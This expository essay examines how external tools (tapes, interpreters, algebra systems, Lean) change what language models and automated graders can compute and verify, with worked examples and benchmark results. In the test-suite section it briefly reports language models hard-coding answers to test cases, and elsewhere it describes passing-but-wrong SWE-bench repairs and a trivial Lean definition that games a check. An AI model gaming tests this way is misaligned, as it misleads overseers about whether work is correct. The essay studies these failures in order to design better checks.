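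The second tool is a tape with no end. Its commands read the current cell, write a symbol there, or move one cell left or right. A recurrent model of fixed size can use it to simulate any Turing machine. The model keeps the machine's current state in its own state and sends "read". It then looks up the returned symbol in the machine's table, writes the new symbol, moves the head and updates the state. After each cycle, the tool's tape matches the Turing machine's tape. The combined system is therefore Turing complete, meaning it can compute anything a Turing machine can.

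Checking whether two n-bit strings u and v are equal shows how much the tape saves. Without a tool, the model needs at least 2^n states. If it had fewer, two different first strings u and u′ would leave it in the same state, so it would give the same answer for both when the second string is u, and one of those answers would be wrong. For 20-bit strings, the minimum is 1,048,576 states. With the tape, one small model works for every length. It marks the first unmarked bit of u, compares it with the first unmarked bit of v, marks that too, and repeats. A grader makes the same kind of comparison when it checks a program's output against a stored answer.

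The tape matters less for transformers. With an unlimited chain of thought, a transformer can already simulate every Turing machine, so a tape does not let it solve any more problems. Zubić and colleagues do not cover running time or training, and they do not classify tools of intermediate power, such as counters and stacks.

The product construction depends on the restricted interface. Without that restriction, as Zubić and colleagues warn, even a one-bit tool can perform unlimited computation internally. The definition in *To Infinity and Beyond* has no such restriction, so under it the claim that tools make models more powerful is meaningless unless the tool is specified. A code interpreter also has an open interface, since it accepts programs of any length. The reduction argument relies on this to put a whole program into one query.

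### Comparing tools with extra depth, and searching by thresholds

Developers can also add power without a tool by running the same block of layers several times, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with about log n repetitions and enough blank tokens solves exactly the problems in TC1. For 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10. TC1 is like TC0 except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to log n. It includes deciding whether a path connects two points of a network, a problem that most theorists expect to be outside TC0. The reduction lemma gives part of this result. Path-finding is complete for the class NL, so a log-depth transformer that can find paths can solve every problem in NL.

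In *Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles*, Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande (2026) treat function calls as oracles and compare them with this kind of extra depth. They conclude that, given comparable resources, a transformer with tools can do strictly more than one with log depth. The gain depends on the tool. With a multiplier and a fixed number of rounds, the transformer stays in TC0, which is inside TC1. With a polynomial-time interpreter, it covers all of P, which contains TC1, but nobody has proved that P is larger than TC1. A tool that solves a PSPACE-complete problem provably takes the transformer beyond TC1, because PSPACE allows polynomial memory and a program can evaluate TC1 circuits with only about (log n)² memory.

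Tiwari and colleagues also show how to find an optimum with a tool that only answers threshold questions, such as "is there a solution with value at most v?" If there are B possible values, binary search needs about log₂ B queries. Each threshold depends on the previous answers, so the queries are adaptive. Between queries, the network only has to compute the next threshold, which a constant-depth transformer with ordinary softmax attention can do.

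Suppose a student has to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns, and its length is a whole number from 1 to 1,000 km. If the shortest trip is 612 km, the search runs as follows.

| Query | Is there a trip of at most … km? | Answer | Lengths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | No | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Yes | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | Yes | 501–625 |
| 4 | 563 | No | 564–625 |
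| 5 | 594 | No | 595–625 |
| 6 | 610 | No | 611–625 |
| 7 | 618 | Yes | 611–618 |
| 8 | 614 | Yes | 611–614 |
| 9 | 612 | Yes | 611–612 |
| 10 | 611 | No | 612 |

Checking a claimed optimum takes two queries. If the student claims 612 km, the grader asks whether there is a trip of at most 612 km and whether there is one of at most 611 km. The claim is right exactly when the first answer is yes and the second is no. The grader can send both queries at once, because neither depends on the other's answer. If the student also hands in the route, the grader can add up its length and needs only the second query. Finding the optimum among a million possible lengths would take 20 queries, while checking it would still take two.

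The query about 611 km is probably the harder one for the tool, because a yes has a short certificate, the route itself, while a no means that every route is longer than 611 km.

### Which separations are proved

A tool lets the combined system solve new problems only if its complexity class is larger than the base machine's. Mathematicians have proved that one class is larger than the other for a few pairs and only conjecture it for others. In the table, "single pass" means one pass with blank padding tokens, and "chain of thought" means a chain of thought of polynomial length.

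| Base machine | Tool | The tool adds problems if | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, constant precision | Counter | AC0 ≠ TC0 | Proved |
| Single pass, log n bits | Multiplier, fixed number of calls | Never | Proved to add none |
| Single pass, log n bits | Polynomial-time interpreter | TC0 ≠ P | Open |
| Single pass, log n bits | SAT solver | TC0 ≠ NP | Open |
| Chain of thought | Polynomial-time interpreter | Never | Proved to add none |
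| Chain of thought | SAT solver | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Chain of thought | Interpreter with no time limit | Some decidable problem is outside P | Proved |

The last row follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with exponential time can solve problems that no polynomial-time program can. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n-by-n board.

Kolaitis and Sengupta place LOGSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory proportional to log n, between TC0 and P. Nobody has proved that it differs from either class. The SAT solver's gain over a single pass is the safest of the open cases, because TC0 could equal NP only if TC0 equalled P and P equalled NP. Proving either separation would therefore prove that the solver adds power.

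Researchers sometimes describe the gap in knowledge about TC0 as even wider. In slides from April 2026, Chen, Tal and Wang list whether TC0 contains all of NEXP as a big open problem. NEXP is a class like NP but with certificates of exponential length. Their question allows any circuit for each input length, however hard it is to find. As Svete and colleagues point out, such circuits can even have the answers to an undecidable problem built in, one for each length. The table assumes that a simple procedure generates the circuits. TC0 is then part of P, so some problems in NEXP are outside it by the time hierarchy theorem.

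The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP settle none of the open rows. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the result is about circuits that use only addition and multiplication and must produce the right formula for all numbers. Ordinary programs can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, which gives them more room for shortcuts. According to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade said that P versus NP will still need new methods.

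Confidence in the open rows rests mainly on decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms. That kind of evidence looks weaker since OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result that Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, dates to late October. The refutation does not change the table, because satisfiability may still take more than polynomial time.

### Counting letters and checking sums

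Tools help a lot even with problems well inside TC0, such as deciding whether a text contains at least 40 Os, although the theory suggests that they should help most with problems the network can't solve alone. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that a majority gate lets a circuit count within a single layer. A token may contain several letters, but each token has a fixed number of Os, so the network only has to add these numbers up. Qwen3-8B still miscounted the Os in the letter in capitals, even though it wrote out its reasoning, so the interpreter made up for something that the network could in principle have learned.

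*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) studies this effect in small models that check their own solutions. In a first test, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B had to judge whether sums of three-digit numbers were correct. Its accuracy fell steadily as the sums grew from three numbers to ten. When the model could write and run code, most of the drop disappeared. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so here too the tool did not let the model solve a new kind of problem.

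Their explanation is that small models have too little room to memorize. Suppose a verifier has to judge equations a + b = c, where a and b are below M. They argue that without a tool, the amount of information the trained weights must hold about the training data grows like M³, and that with a tool the weights need hold none. For M = 1,000 there are about two billion possible equations. But the first bound treats each equation as a separate fact. Addition follows a short rule, and a network that had learned to carry digits would not need to store the equations individually. The second bound assumes that the model already calls the tool correctly.

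The memory argument fits facts better than arithmetic, because no short rule generates the dates of battles. *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory* proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store in its weights, while a model that looks facts up has no such limit. Kang and colleagues let the verifier consult documents on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many fields, and the gain depended heavily on which documents it received. On history questions, the system answered 27.3% correctly with a trained reward model alone, 32.7% when the verifier also had three retrieved Wikipedia documents, and 38.7% with better documents that GPT-4o had written.

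For mathematics, T1 uses a small model to generate up to 64 solutions to a problem. The verifier writes code to check the calculations in each solution and discards the solutions that fail. A reward model, which is the same small model with different training, then scores the rest. With this filter, Llama-3.2-1B did better on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, than the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 did with a single attempt. This comparison reflects both the tool and the extra attempts, but the tool clearly contributed, because without the filter the small model needed all 64 solutions to match the larger model.

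The filter helped larger reward models somewhat less. On the MATH problems, it added 5.2 percentage points with a 1-billion-parameter model and 4.0 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the gain fell from 2.7 points to 1.5. This is consistent with the tool mostly correcting mistakes that better networks make less often, although three model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

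The filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, where much of the checking is calculation. It lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest of the five difficulty levels. The filter can only reject solutions, so when the model writes a wrong check that rejects a correct solution, the later stage cannot recover it.

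## Choosing which checks to hand to which tool

A requirement usually breaks up into several checks, and each tool can settle only some of them. A tool's answer also establishes less than it seems to. For example, when an interpreter prints "True", this shows only that one program printed "True" on one run. Assigning checks to tools therefore requires knowing what each tool's answer establishes and which decisions it leaves to the network.

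### One run of an interpreter

If an interpreter returns the output o for a program c, then c finished within the time limit and printed o. If the limit passes first, the timeout doesn't show the grader whether c would have finished a second later or run forever.

A single run can settle a claim about many cases if the program checks all of them. Suppose a student claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A short loop confirms this. If the student claims it for every whole number n, a run can refute the claim but can't confirm it. A loop that stopped at n = 39 would miss the first counterexample, which is 1,681 = 41 × 41 at n = 40.

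A tool's arithmetic can also differ from exact arithmetic. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` returns `False` because the interpreter stores each decimal as the nearest binary fraction it can represent. The grader has to use exact fractions instead or set a tolerance for the difference.

Running times need similar care. If a sorting program takes four times as long whenever the list doubles in length, its running time probably grows like n². But the measurements cover only a few lists on one machine, and a growth rate describes lists of every length, so the network has to read the code to settle the question.

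### Test suites and the faults they miss

A program that passes a test suite has returned the expected outputs for the tested inputs, but its behaviour on other inputs is still unknown. A failed test means the program is faulty only if the expected output was correct.

How much a pass is worth depends on how rare the remaining faults are. Suppose the tester draws inputs at random from some distribution, and a particular fault shows up on a share p of the inputs in that distribution. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, so n tests all miss it with probability

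(1 − p)^n.

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | Chance that 20 tests miss it | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 20 / −ln(1 − p). For small p this is close to 3/p, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests.

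The formula gives the false accept rate for programs with this fault. If one program in five has a fault with p = 1% and the others are correct, 37% of the faulty programs pass 100 tests, and about 8.4% of the programs that pass are faulty.

Real test suites can do much better or much worse than the formula. If a function crashes on the empty list and a tester picks list lengths uniformly at random from 0 to 99, then p is 1% and a hundred tests miss the crash 37% of the time. An experienced tester would test the empty list and find the crash with one test. In the earlier example, every test input was already in ascending order, so p was zero for the sorting fault and no number of such tests would find it.

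*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) describes a case where a large test suite missed many faults. Claude's C Compiler, which a language model wrote, passed the "torture test suite" of the established compiler GCC and other tests, but it still had 34 serious bugs that made it translate programs wrongly. These bugs were easy to find, and Regehr argues that they would not have survived if the developers had also used Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random test programs. Generated programs come without expected outputs, so testers usually run each one through several compilers and compare the results. This comparison only shows whether the compilers agree, so it misses any fault they all share.

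The formula also assumes that whoever wrote the program did not fit it to the tests. Regehr has seen language models hard-code the answers to specific test cases into a program. Passing those tests is then no evidence that the program works on other inputs.

Audits of SWE-bench show how often wrong work gets through. In this benchmark, an AI system repairs a reported fault in a real open-source project, and the repair counts as correct if it passes tests from the project. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined repairs by three systems. 7.8% of the repairs counted as correct but failed the developers' full test suite, because the benchmark runs only part of it. They also generated new tests to compare each passing repair with the developers' own repair, and the two behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. A bug report often allows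 several solutions, so a difference is not always a mistake, but on inspection 28.6% of the differing repairs, or about 8% of all passing repairs, were certainly wrong.

### Why no tool can test correctness in general

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it is correct on all inputs. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case which ones have it.

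The proof is a reduction. Suppose a tool C could decide, for every program, whether it correctly removes repeats from a list. Given any program q and input y, we can write a new program that first runs q on y, ignores the result, and then removes the repeats from its list by a method known to work. If q eventually stops, the new program is correct. If q runs forever, the new program never returns a list, so it is incorrect. C's answer about the new program would reveal whether q stops on y. No program can decide that for every q and y, so C cannot exist.

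The theorem applies to neural networks too, since a computer runs them. But it only rules out a tool that handles every program, always returns an answer and is never wrong. A tool can still determine whether particular programs have a property, for example by checking a proof about them. It can also try every input when there are finitely many and each run has a time limit. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as having fewer than 50 lines.

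### Equal expressions in a computer algebra system

Graders mostly use computer algebra to decide whether two expressions are equal, by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. This always works for polynomials with rational coefficients. The system multiplies out the brackets and collects like terms, and the two polynomials are equal exactly when every coefficient of the difference is zero.

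No method always works once formulas can use more functions. Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula in one variable x is zero for every real x, if the formula can contain fractions, π, ln 2, addition, subtraction, multiplication, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, nested in any way.

A modern version of the proof starts from polynomial equations. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial P with whole-number coefficients, whether P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. The sine function carries this difficulty over to the real numbers, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is whole. For two variables, the sum

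P(x, y)² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy)

is therefore zero somewhere exactly when P = 0 has a whole-number solution. By putting suitable factors in front of the terms and packing all the variables into one, again with sines, one gets a formula G(x) that falls below 1 somewhere exactly when there is a solution. Now consider

|G(x) − 1| − (G(x) − 1).

The expression is positive where G is below 1 and zero everywhere else, where the two parts cancel. It is zero for every x exactly when P = 0 has no whole-number solution, so an algorithm that could tell whether any such expression is always zero could also tell whether each such equation has one.

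Systems deal with this by sometimes returning no verdict. In SymPy, a computer algebra library for Python, the method that compares two expressions returns True, False or None, and None means it could not decide. If a system fails to simplify the difference between two expressions to zero, the result is also inconclusive, because the system may lack the right rule.

Substituting numbers into two expressions often shows quickly that they differ, but agreement at a few points is weaker evidence that they are equal. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, so it looks like a whole number when calculated to 25 digits.

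Even a definite "equal" may rest on assumptions that the output doesn't show. Most computer algebra systems simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the first expression has no value at x = 1. The square root of x² equals x only if x is not negative. The network has to infer from the question which values of x matter and pass this on to the system. It must also decide whether an equal expression is enough to answer the question. If the task is to factorise x² + 2x + 1, a student who returns the same expression hasn't answered it, even though the two are equal.

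### CoSineVerifier and answers to science questions

Tools are well suited to comparing a student's answer with a reference answer. Graders that compare texts by fixed rules can fail to match even 2\*2 with 4. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trains a grader with 4 billion parameters for this job. The grader receives a question, an answer and a reference answer, and decides whether it needs a tool. If it does, it sends code to a Python interpreter or a request to a unit converter, reads the output and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

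On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult comparisons, the trained grader was right 91.9% of the time, against 84.1% for the model it started from and 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3. On the 2,500 science questions of SCI-Bench, the three models were right 89.7%, 82.4% and 87.5% of the time, in the same order. The trained grader averaged 95 tokens per verdict, against 870 for the model it started from.

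The tool accounts for only part of this gain. Feng and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter grader that outputs its verdict directly, without tools or written reasoning. It scored 85.4% and 85.9%, so the tool-using version was 6.5 and 3.8 percentage points better. The two started from slightly different models and were trained differently, so the comparison is rough.

The grader also had to learn to use the tool well. After a first round of training on examples of tool calls, it was right in 76.9% of the cases where it used a tool. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and gave a bonus when a tool had contributed, raised this to 90.0%. The interpreter did not change between the two measurements, so the improvement came from how the network chose when to call it, what to send and how to use the result.

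Feng and colleagues also had language models classify what was wrong in 63,374 comparisons on which their labelling models had disagreed. Wrong calculations made up 25% and mistakes in rounding or interval endpoints 8%, and exact calculation helps most with these. In 16% the answer was in the wrong format, and in another 16% it left out something the question asked for. A calculator can't detect an omission unless the network has first listed what a complete answer contains. In 6% the question or the reference answer was defective. A tool that compares the answer with the reference can establish only whether they match, so if the reference is wrong, the grader will pass wrong answers and fail right ones.

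### Checking a proof and searching for one

A proof assistant checks a formal proof of a formal statement. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports, barring bugs in the assistant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a statement has been proved from what the statement means, which Lean cannot determine.

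If Lean accepts a proof that a function always returns a list without repeats, that result covers every input, including those a test suite would leave out. The proof is about the function as defined in Lean, so someone must still check that the program people run is the same function.

The grader also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof, and Lean can mark a theorem as proved even though a lemma it relies on contains this placeholder. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean reveals such gaps, because the placeholder appears as an extra axiom. A complete proof normally uses at most three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this check on the November 2026 proof. All 175,187 of its modules compiled, and its five main theorems depended only on the three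 standard axioms.

Reservoir's *Comparator* guards against a solver who proves a different statement from the one set. The grader, or a trusted person, writes a challenge file containing the statement without its proof, and the solver supplies a file with the proof. If Comparator accepts, the solver has proved the challenge statement using only permitted axioms, and Lean's kernel (the core program that checks each step) has accepted the proof.

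Checking a proof with a tool can still leave a judgment to the network. Some challenges require the solver to fill in a definition as well as a proof. One might require a statement S and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to S, in the hope that the solver will put "true" or "false" for S. The solver could instead define S as the Riemann hypothesis and prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself. That proof would be valid but would not show whether the hypothesis is true. Reservoir therefore recommends that a person or another program always check the definitions that a solver fills in.

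When Lean rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. The rejection means that this particular proof has a gap or a mistake, and Lean usually shows where. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this information to train models. A Lean proof is typically a sequence of tactics, commands that each carry out a step, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors as well as whether the whole proof passes. Kim and Yun treat the tactics before the first error as sound and everything after it as failed. A grader can use the same report to give partial marks, but a sound step may not help prove the statement, so the network has to judge whether the student's approach was promising.

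Searching for a proof is a separate and much harder job. In Kim and Yun's experiments, a language model writes complete proofs and Lean checks each one, with a 15-second limit. On the MiniF2F benchmark of competition problems, their best model proved 57.1% of the statements within 32 attempts and 59.2% within 64. The benchmark's statements are meant to be provable, so a grader that treated a failed search as a refutation would have rejected about two fifths of them. To show that a claim is false, the grader needs a counterexample or a proof of the claim's negation.

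One job is to check a certificate, such as a proof, and the other is to find it. A program could try all possible proofs in order of length, and it would eventually find one if one existed. If none existed, it would run forever, and in general the grader would have no way to know when to give up. A public leaderboard from Lean separates the two jobs. Entrants find proofs any way they like, and Comparator checks them automatically.

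A grader can use Lean to check a claim in two very different ways. If the work includes a formal proof, Lean can check it in one call. If the work is an argument in English, the network has to formalise the statement and find a proof itself. Success then shows that the statement is true, but not that the student's argument for it was good.

### The Lean versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs

The proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on November 23, 2026 show what a reader gains from a proof assistant and what is left to do. They concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the chosen numbers, and adds up the products for all possible choices. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant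 is ad − bc. The theorem is that small circuits of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent, although they can compute the determinant.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Aaronson describes the arguments in both papers as a highly nontrivial compression followed by a diagonal argument. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem holds does not have to follow these arguments, because Lean has checked every step.

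The reader still has to confirm that the files amount to a complete check. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes three questions that a computer can answer: whether the collection of files compiles, whether the compiled files include the one with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only the standard axioms.

The reader still has to check the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually a small part of the files. For VP ≠ VNP, the reader has to find out how the files define a circuit, its size and the permanent, and which constants a circuit may use.

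The number system also matters. Anthropic's title includes the phrase "every field", where a field is any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Aaronson says the lower bounds cover every field except those of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In those fields plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem that covers every field must therefore use another formula in characteristic 2, and the reader has to check the Lean statement to see how it treats that case.

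The statement also determines how strong the certified result is. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum circuit size of exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's gives exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), where Ω hides a constant factor. A Lean file that stated only "VP ≠ VNP" would certify neither bound. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, so either is enough for VP ≠ VNP, but the first is a stronger theorem. If the hidden constants were 1 and the logarithms natural, the first bound would exceed n² from about n = 3,000 and the second only from about n = 9 million.

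A Lean file that accompanies a paper may not contain the paper's main result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks at the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. A grader that checked only whether the code compiled would have counted all of these results as formally proved.

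Lean also doesn't check whether the paper is well written, whether its English argument matches the formal one, or whether the result is new. These may be separate requirements for a grader of mathematical papers, and the network still has to judge them.

### Requirements with no executable check

Some requirements have no tool that can check them. Regehr uses the term "executable oracle" for any program that can expose bad work automatically, such as a test suite, a random test generator or a tool that measures speed. Regehr argues that a language model tends to do badly on whatever these programs leave uncontrolled, and then asks which aspects of software they can't control.

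Software architecture is the main example. A language model wrote JustHTML, a program for reading web pages, with the help of a large existing test suite. The tests kept the program's behaviour on course, but the model produced an architecture that blocked further development, and the human author had to lead it through a reorganisation. A good architecture makes later changes easy, but nobody can try those changes before knowing what they will be. Researchers have proposed numerical measures of how well a program separates its parts, but Regehr doubts that these measures would make useful feedback.

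Tests of a program's behaviour also miss unnecessary complexity. Regehr asked for a small addition to LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, and the model also produced an elaborate mechanism to stop parallel processes from interfering with each other. According to Regehr, the mechanism had no purpose because LLVM runs only one process of this kind at a time. It would have passed any behavioural test, and recognising the problem requires knowing how LLVM works. A person also has to judge the look and feel of a graphical interface. Security can be tested only in part, because random testing finds many weaknesses but may miss others, such as the wrong use of an encryption library.

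These aspects can decide whether work is acceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written repairs from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of their objections were about faults the tests had missed, and others were about code quality.

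Several tools together may cover a requirement that no single tool can, so it helps to look for such a combination before giving the requirement to the network. Regehr had a language model write transfer functions, the parts of a compiler that work out what is certain about a result from what is known about the inputs. One tool checked soundness, which requires that everything the function reports about the result follow from what is known about the inputs. Another measured precision, which is how much the function establishes about the result. A function that reports nothing passes the soundness check, and unsound functions can score well on precision more easily. Using both tools left little room for bad work, and the results were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler.

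No such pair is known for architecture. A duplicate finder can supply evidence by listing passages that occur twice, but the network still has to judge whether merging them would make the program clearer.

### Dividing up a program and its explanation

Most work mixes all these kinds of requirement. Suppose a student has to write a Python function that returns the exact sum 1² + 2² + … + n² for any whole number n from 0 to 1,000,000, without a loop, and to explain to a classmate why the method works. The student hands in

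```
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) * (2 * n + 1) / 6
```

and writes: "The formula gives 1, 5 and 14 for n = 1, 2 and 3. These are the right sums, so it works for every n."

A grader could divide the requirement as follows.

| Check | Assigned to | What the network still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function return the exact sum for every n from 0 to 1,000,000? | Interpreter, trying every n | Whether the comparison program is right |
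| Is the formula correct for every n? | Computer algebra system | That the two equations it checks are enough |
| Does the code avoid loops? | Program that reads the code's structure | Whether a built-in function that loops internally would count |
| Does the explanation justify the formula? | Network | Everything |
| Could a classmate follow it? | Network | Everything |
| Is the code readable? | Network | Everything |

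The first check covers a finite range, so the grader can test every input instead of relying on a test suite. A loop that keeps a running total and compares it with the function's output goes through all 1,000,001 inputs in about a second and shows that the function is wrong. The / operator makes Python return a floating-point number, which holds only about 16 significant digits. Every result up to n = 300,000 is exact, but at n = 1,000,000 the function's answer differs from the true sum, 333,333,833,333,500,000, by 32.

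A test suite might well have missed this fault. Someone who tried only values of n up to 100 would never see it, however many tests they ran. If they drew n uniformly from the whole range, about 60% of inputs would trigger it, so five tests would all miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The student can fix the fault by using // for whole-number division.

For the second check, let F(n) be the formula. The computer algebra system finds that F(n) − F(n − 1) − n² expands to 0 and that F(0) = 0. So the formula starts at the right value and grows by n² at step n, which makes it correct for every n. The system confirmed only the two polynomial equations, and the network had to infer the general claim from them. If the student had supplied a Lean proof of the formula, Lean could have checked that inference too. Without one, searching for a proof would add little here.

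The student's formula is right, but the explanation fails because three correct values do not show that a formula always works. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40. No tool in the table checks the student's reasoning, so a grader that treated the algebra system's result of zero as a check on the explanation would pass it.

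## Deciding when to call a tool

For the student's sum of squares, a developer could assign each check to a tool or to the network in advance. A grader that receives many kinds of work has to assign the checks itself. Routing is the decision whether to call a tool, and which one. A grader misses a call if it recognises the student's formula as correct and passes the function without running it, because it could easily overlook the rounding fault that a run reveals. It makes a needless call if it uses a tool to count the words in the explanation to find out whether a classmate could follow it. It calls the wrong tool if, for example, it uses computer algebra to decide whether the student's reasoning is sound.

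*ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use failures, scores skipped calls and unnecessary calls as separate errors. It also counts a call as skipped if the model only writes it as text in its answer, so no program runs.

### What a call has to gain

Let e₀ be the grader's chance of a wrong verdict without the tool, and e₁ its chance with the tool. If a wrong verdict costs L and a call costs c, including any waiting time, the grader should call the tool when

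(e₀ − e₁) · L > c.

Suppose a grader checks the sums in lab reports. It is wrong 10% of the time by itself and 3% of the time with an interpreter, and each wrong verdict costs $1 to correct. A call then saves 7 cents on average, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. Now suppose the grader also has to judge whether each report is clearly written. The numbers in the interpreter's output distract the grader, raising its error rate on this question from 20% to 21%, so the call would not be worth making even if it were free.

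Errors in writing the query and reading the output also count towards e₁, so a grader that miscopies a figure in 3% of its queries will still be wrong about 3% of the time even if the interpreter is perfect.

False accepts and false rejects often do different amounts of harm. Passing a program that later breaks a website may cost thousands of dollars, while failing a good one may only lead to a second review. The grader therefore has to compare the total expected harm with and without the tool. A tool that causes more errors overall can still be worth calling if it prevents enough of the more harmful ones.

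Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of rule to models that answer questions in *To Call or Not to Call*. They point out that a tool cannot improve a perfect answer. For a grader, this means that the gain e₀ − e₁ is at most e₀. A grader that is right 97% of the time can gain at most 3 percentage points from any tool, but it can lose many more. If it can make only a fixed number of calls, it should make those with the largest gains, which may not be the ones for the hardest work. For example, an interpreter won't help a grader judge whether a poem is moving, even if the grader may often get this wrong.

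Nobody knows e₀ and e₁ for a single new piece of work, but developers can estimate them for a type of work by running the grader with and without the tool on examples whose correct verdicts they know.

### A judge with a plain judge to fall back on

Findeis, Weers and colleagues made this comparison for several types of work in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024, so current judges may score very differently.

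The system works in three steps. First, a language model answers fixed questions about each text, such as whether it might benefit from running code, and the answers determine which tools to run. Second, the system runs each chosen tool once per text. A fact checker splits the text into individual claims and looks up each one using up to three web searches. A code checker and a mathematics checker share an interpreter but have different prompts. Third, a model uses the results to pick the better text.

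If the system finds no useful tool in the first step, it falls back on a judge without tools. If it finds a tool useful for only one of the two texts, it chooses at random between that judge and the tool-using one.

The system chooses all its tools before it sees any results, so at this level its calls are parallel. Earlier prototypes left more of these decisions to the model and were much less reliable.

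The researchers tried several plain judges. In the simplest prompt, they only ask GPT-4o to pick the better text. The strongest, ArenaHard, has longer instructions, which include writing its own answer first. The table gives each GPT-4o judge's agreement, the share of pairs in which it picked the answer known to be better. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test | Prompt of the plain judge | Agreement without tools | Agreement with tools |
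|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simplest | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Strongest | 78% | 80% |
| Hard coding problems | Strongest | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems | Simplest | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems | Strongest | 88% | 93% |

For the factual test, the researchers had a model write two answers to each of 100 prompts, then put one to three false statements into one of them. Tools raised the simplest judge's score by 18 percentage points, but a better prompt raised it by 15 without tools. Someone who tested only the simplest judge would greatly overestimate how much tools help a well-prompted one. Excluding ties, human annotators agreed with the known answer in about 77% of pairs.

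For each of 310 competition problems, the coding test paired a correct solution with a failing one by GPT-4. Every plain judge did worse than guessing, with agreement between 26% and 42%. The researchers suggest that the judges may prefer text that resembles their own output. Running the code removed the preference for the wrong solutions.

On hard arithmetic, the strongest judge without tools beat every version with tools. The test used 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed, and paired each right answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. The versions with tools reached only about 56% agreement. The interpreter did help on RewardMATH, a separate set of 483 mathematics problems, so this failure doesn't extend to mathematics in general.

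On easy coding problems, the tools lowered agreement by up to 9 percentage points. GPT-4-class judges without tools already exceeded 97% agreement, which left less than 3 points to gain. The researchers suspect that running the code added noise.

The fallback rates show how well the first step recognised each type of work. On the long factual, hard coding and hard arithmetic tests, the system fell back on the plain judge in only 0.2% to 2.2% of cases. On general chat and safety prompts, which the tools weren't designed for, it fell back in 73.9%. It still used tools about a quarter of the time on those prompts, and agreement fell by up to about 2 points.

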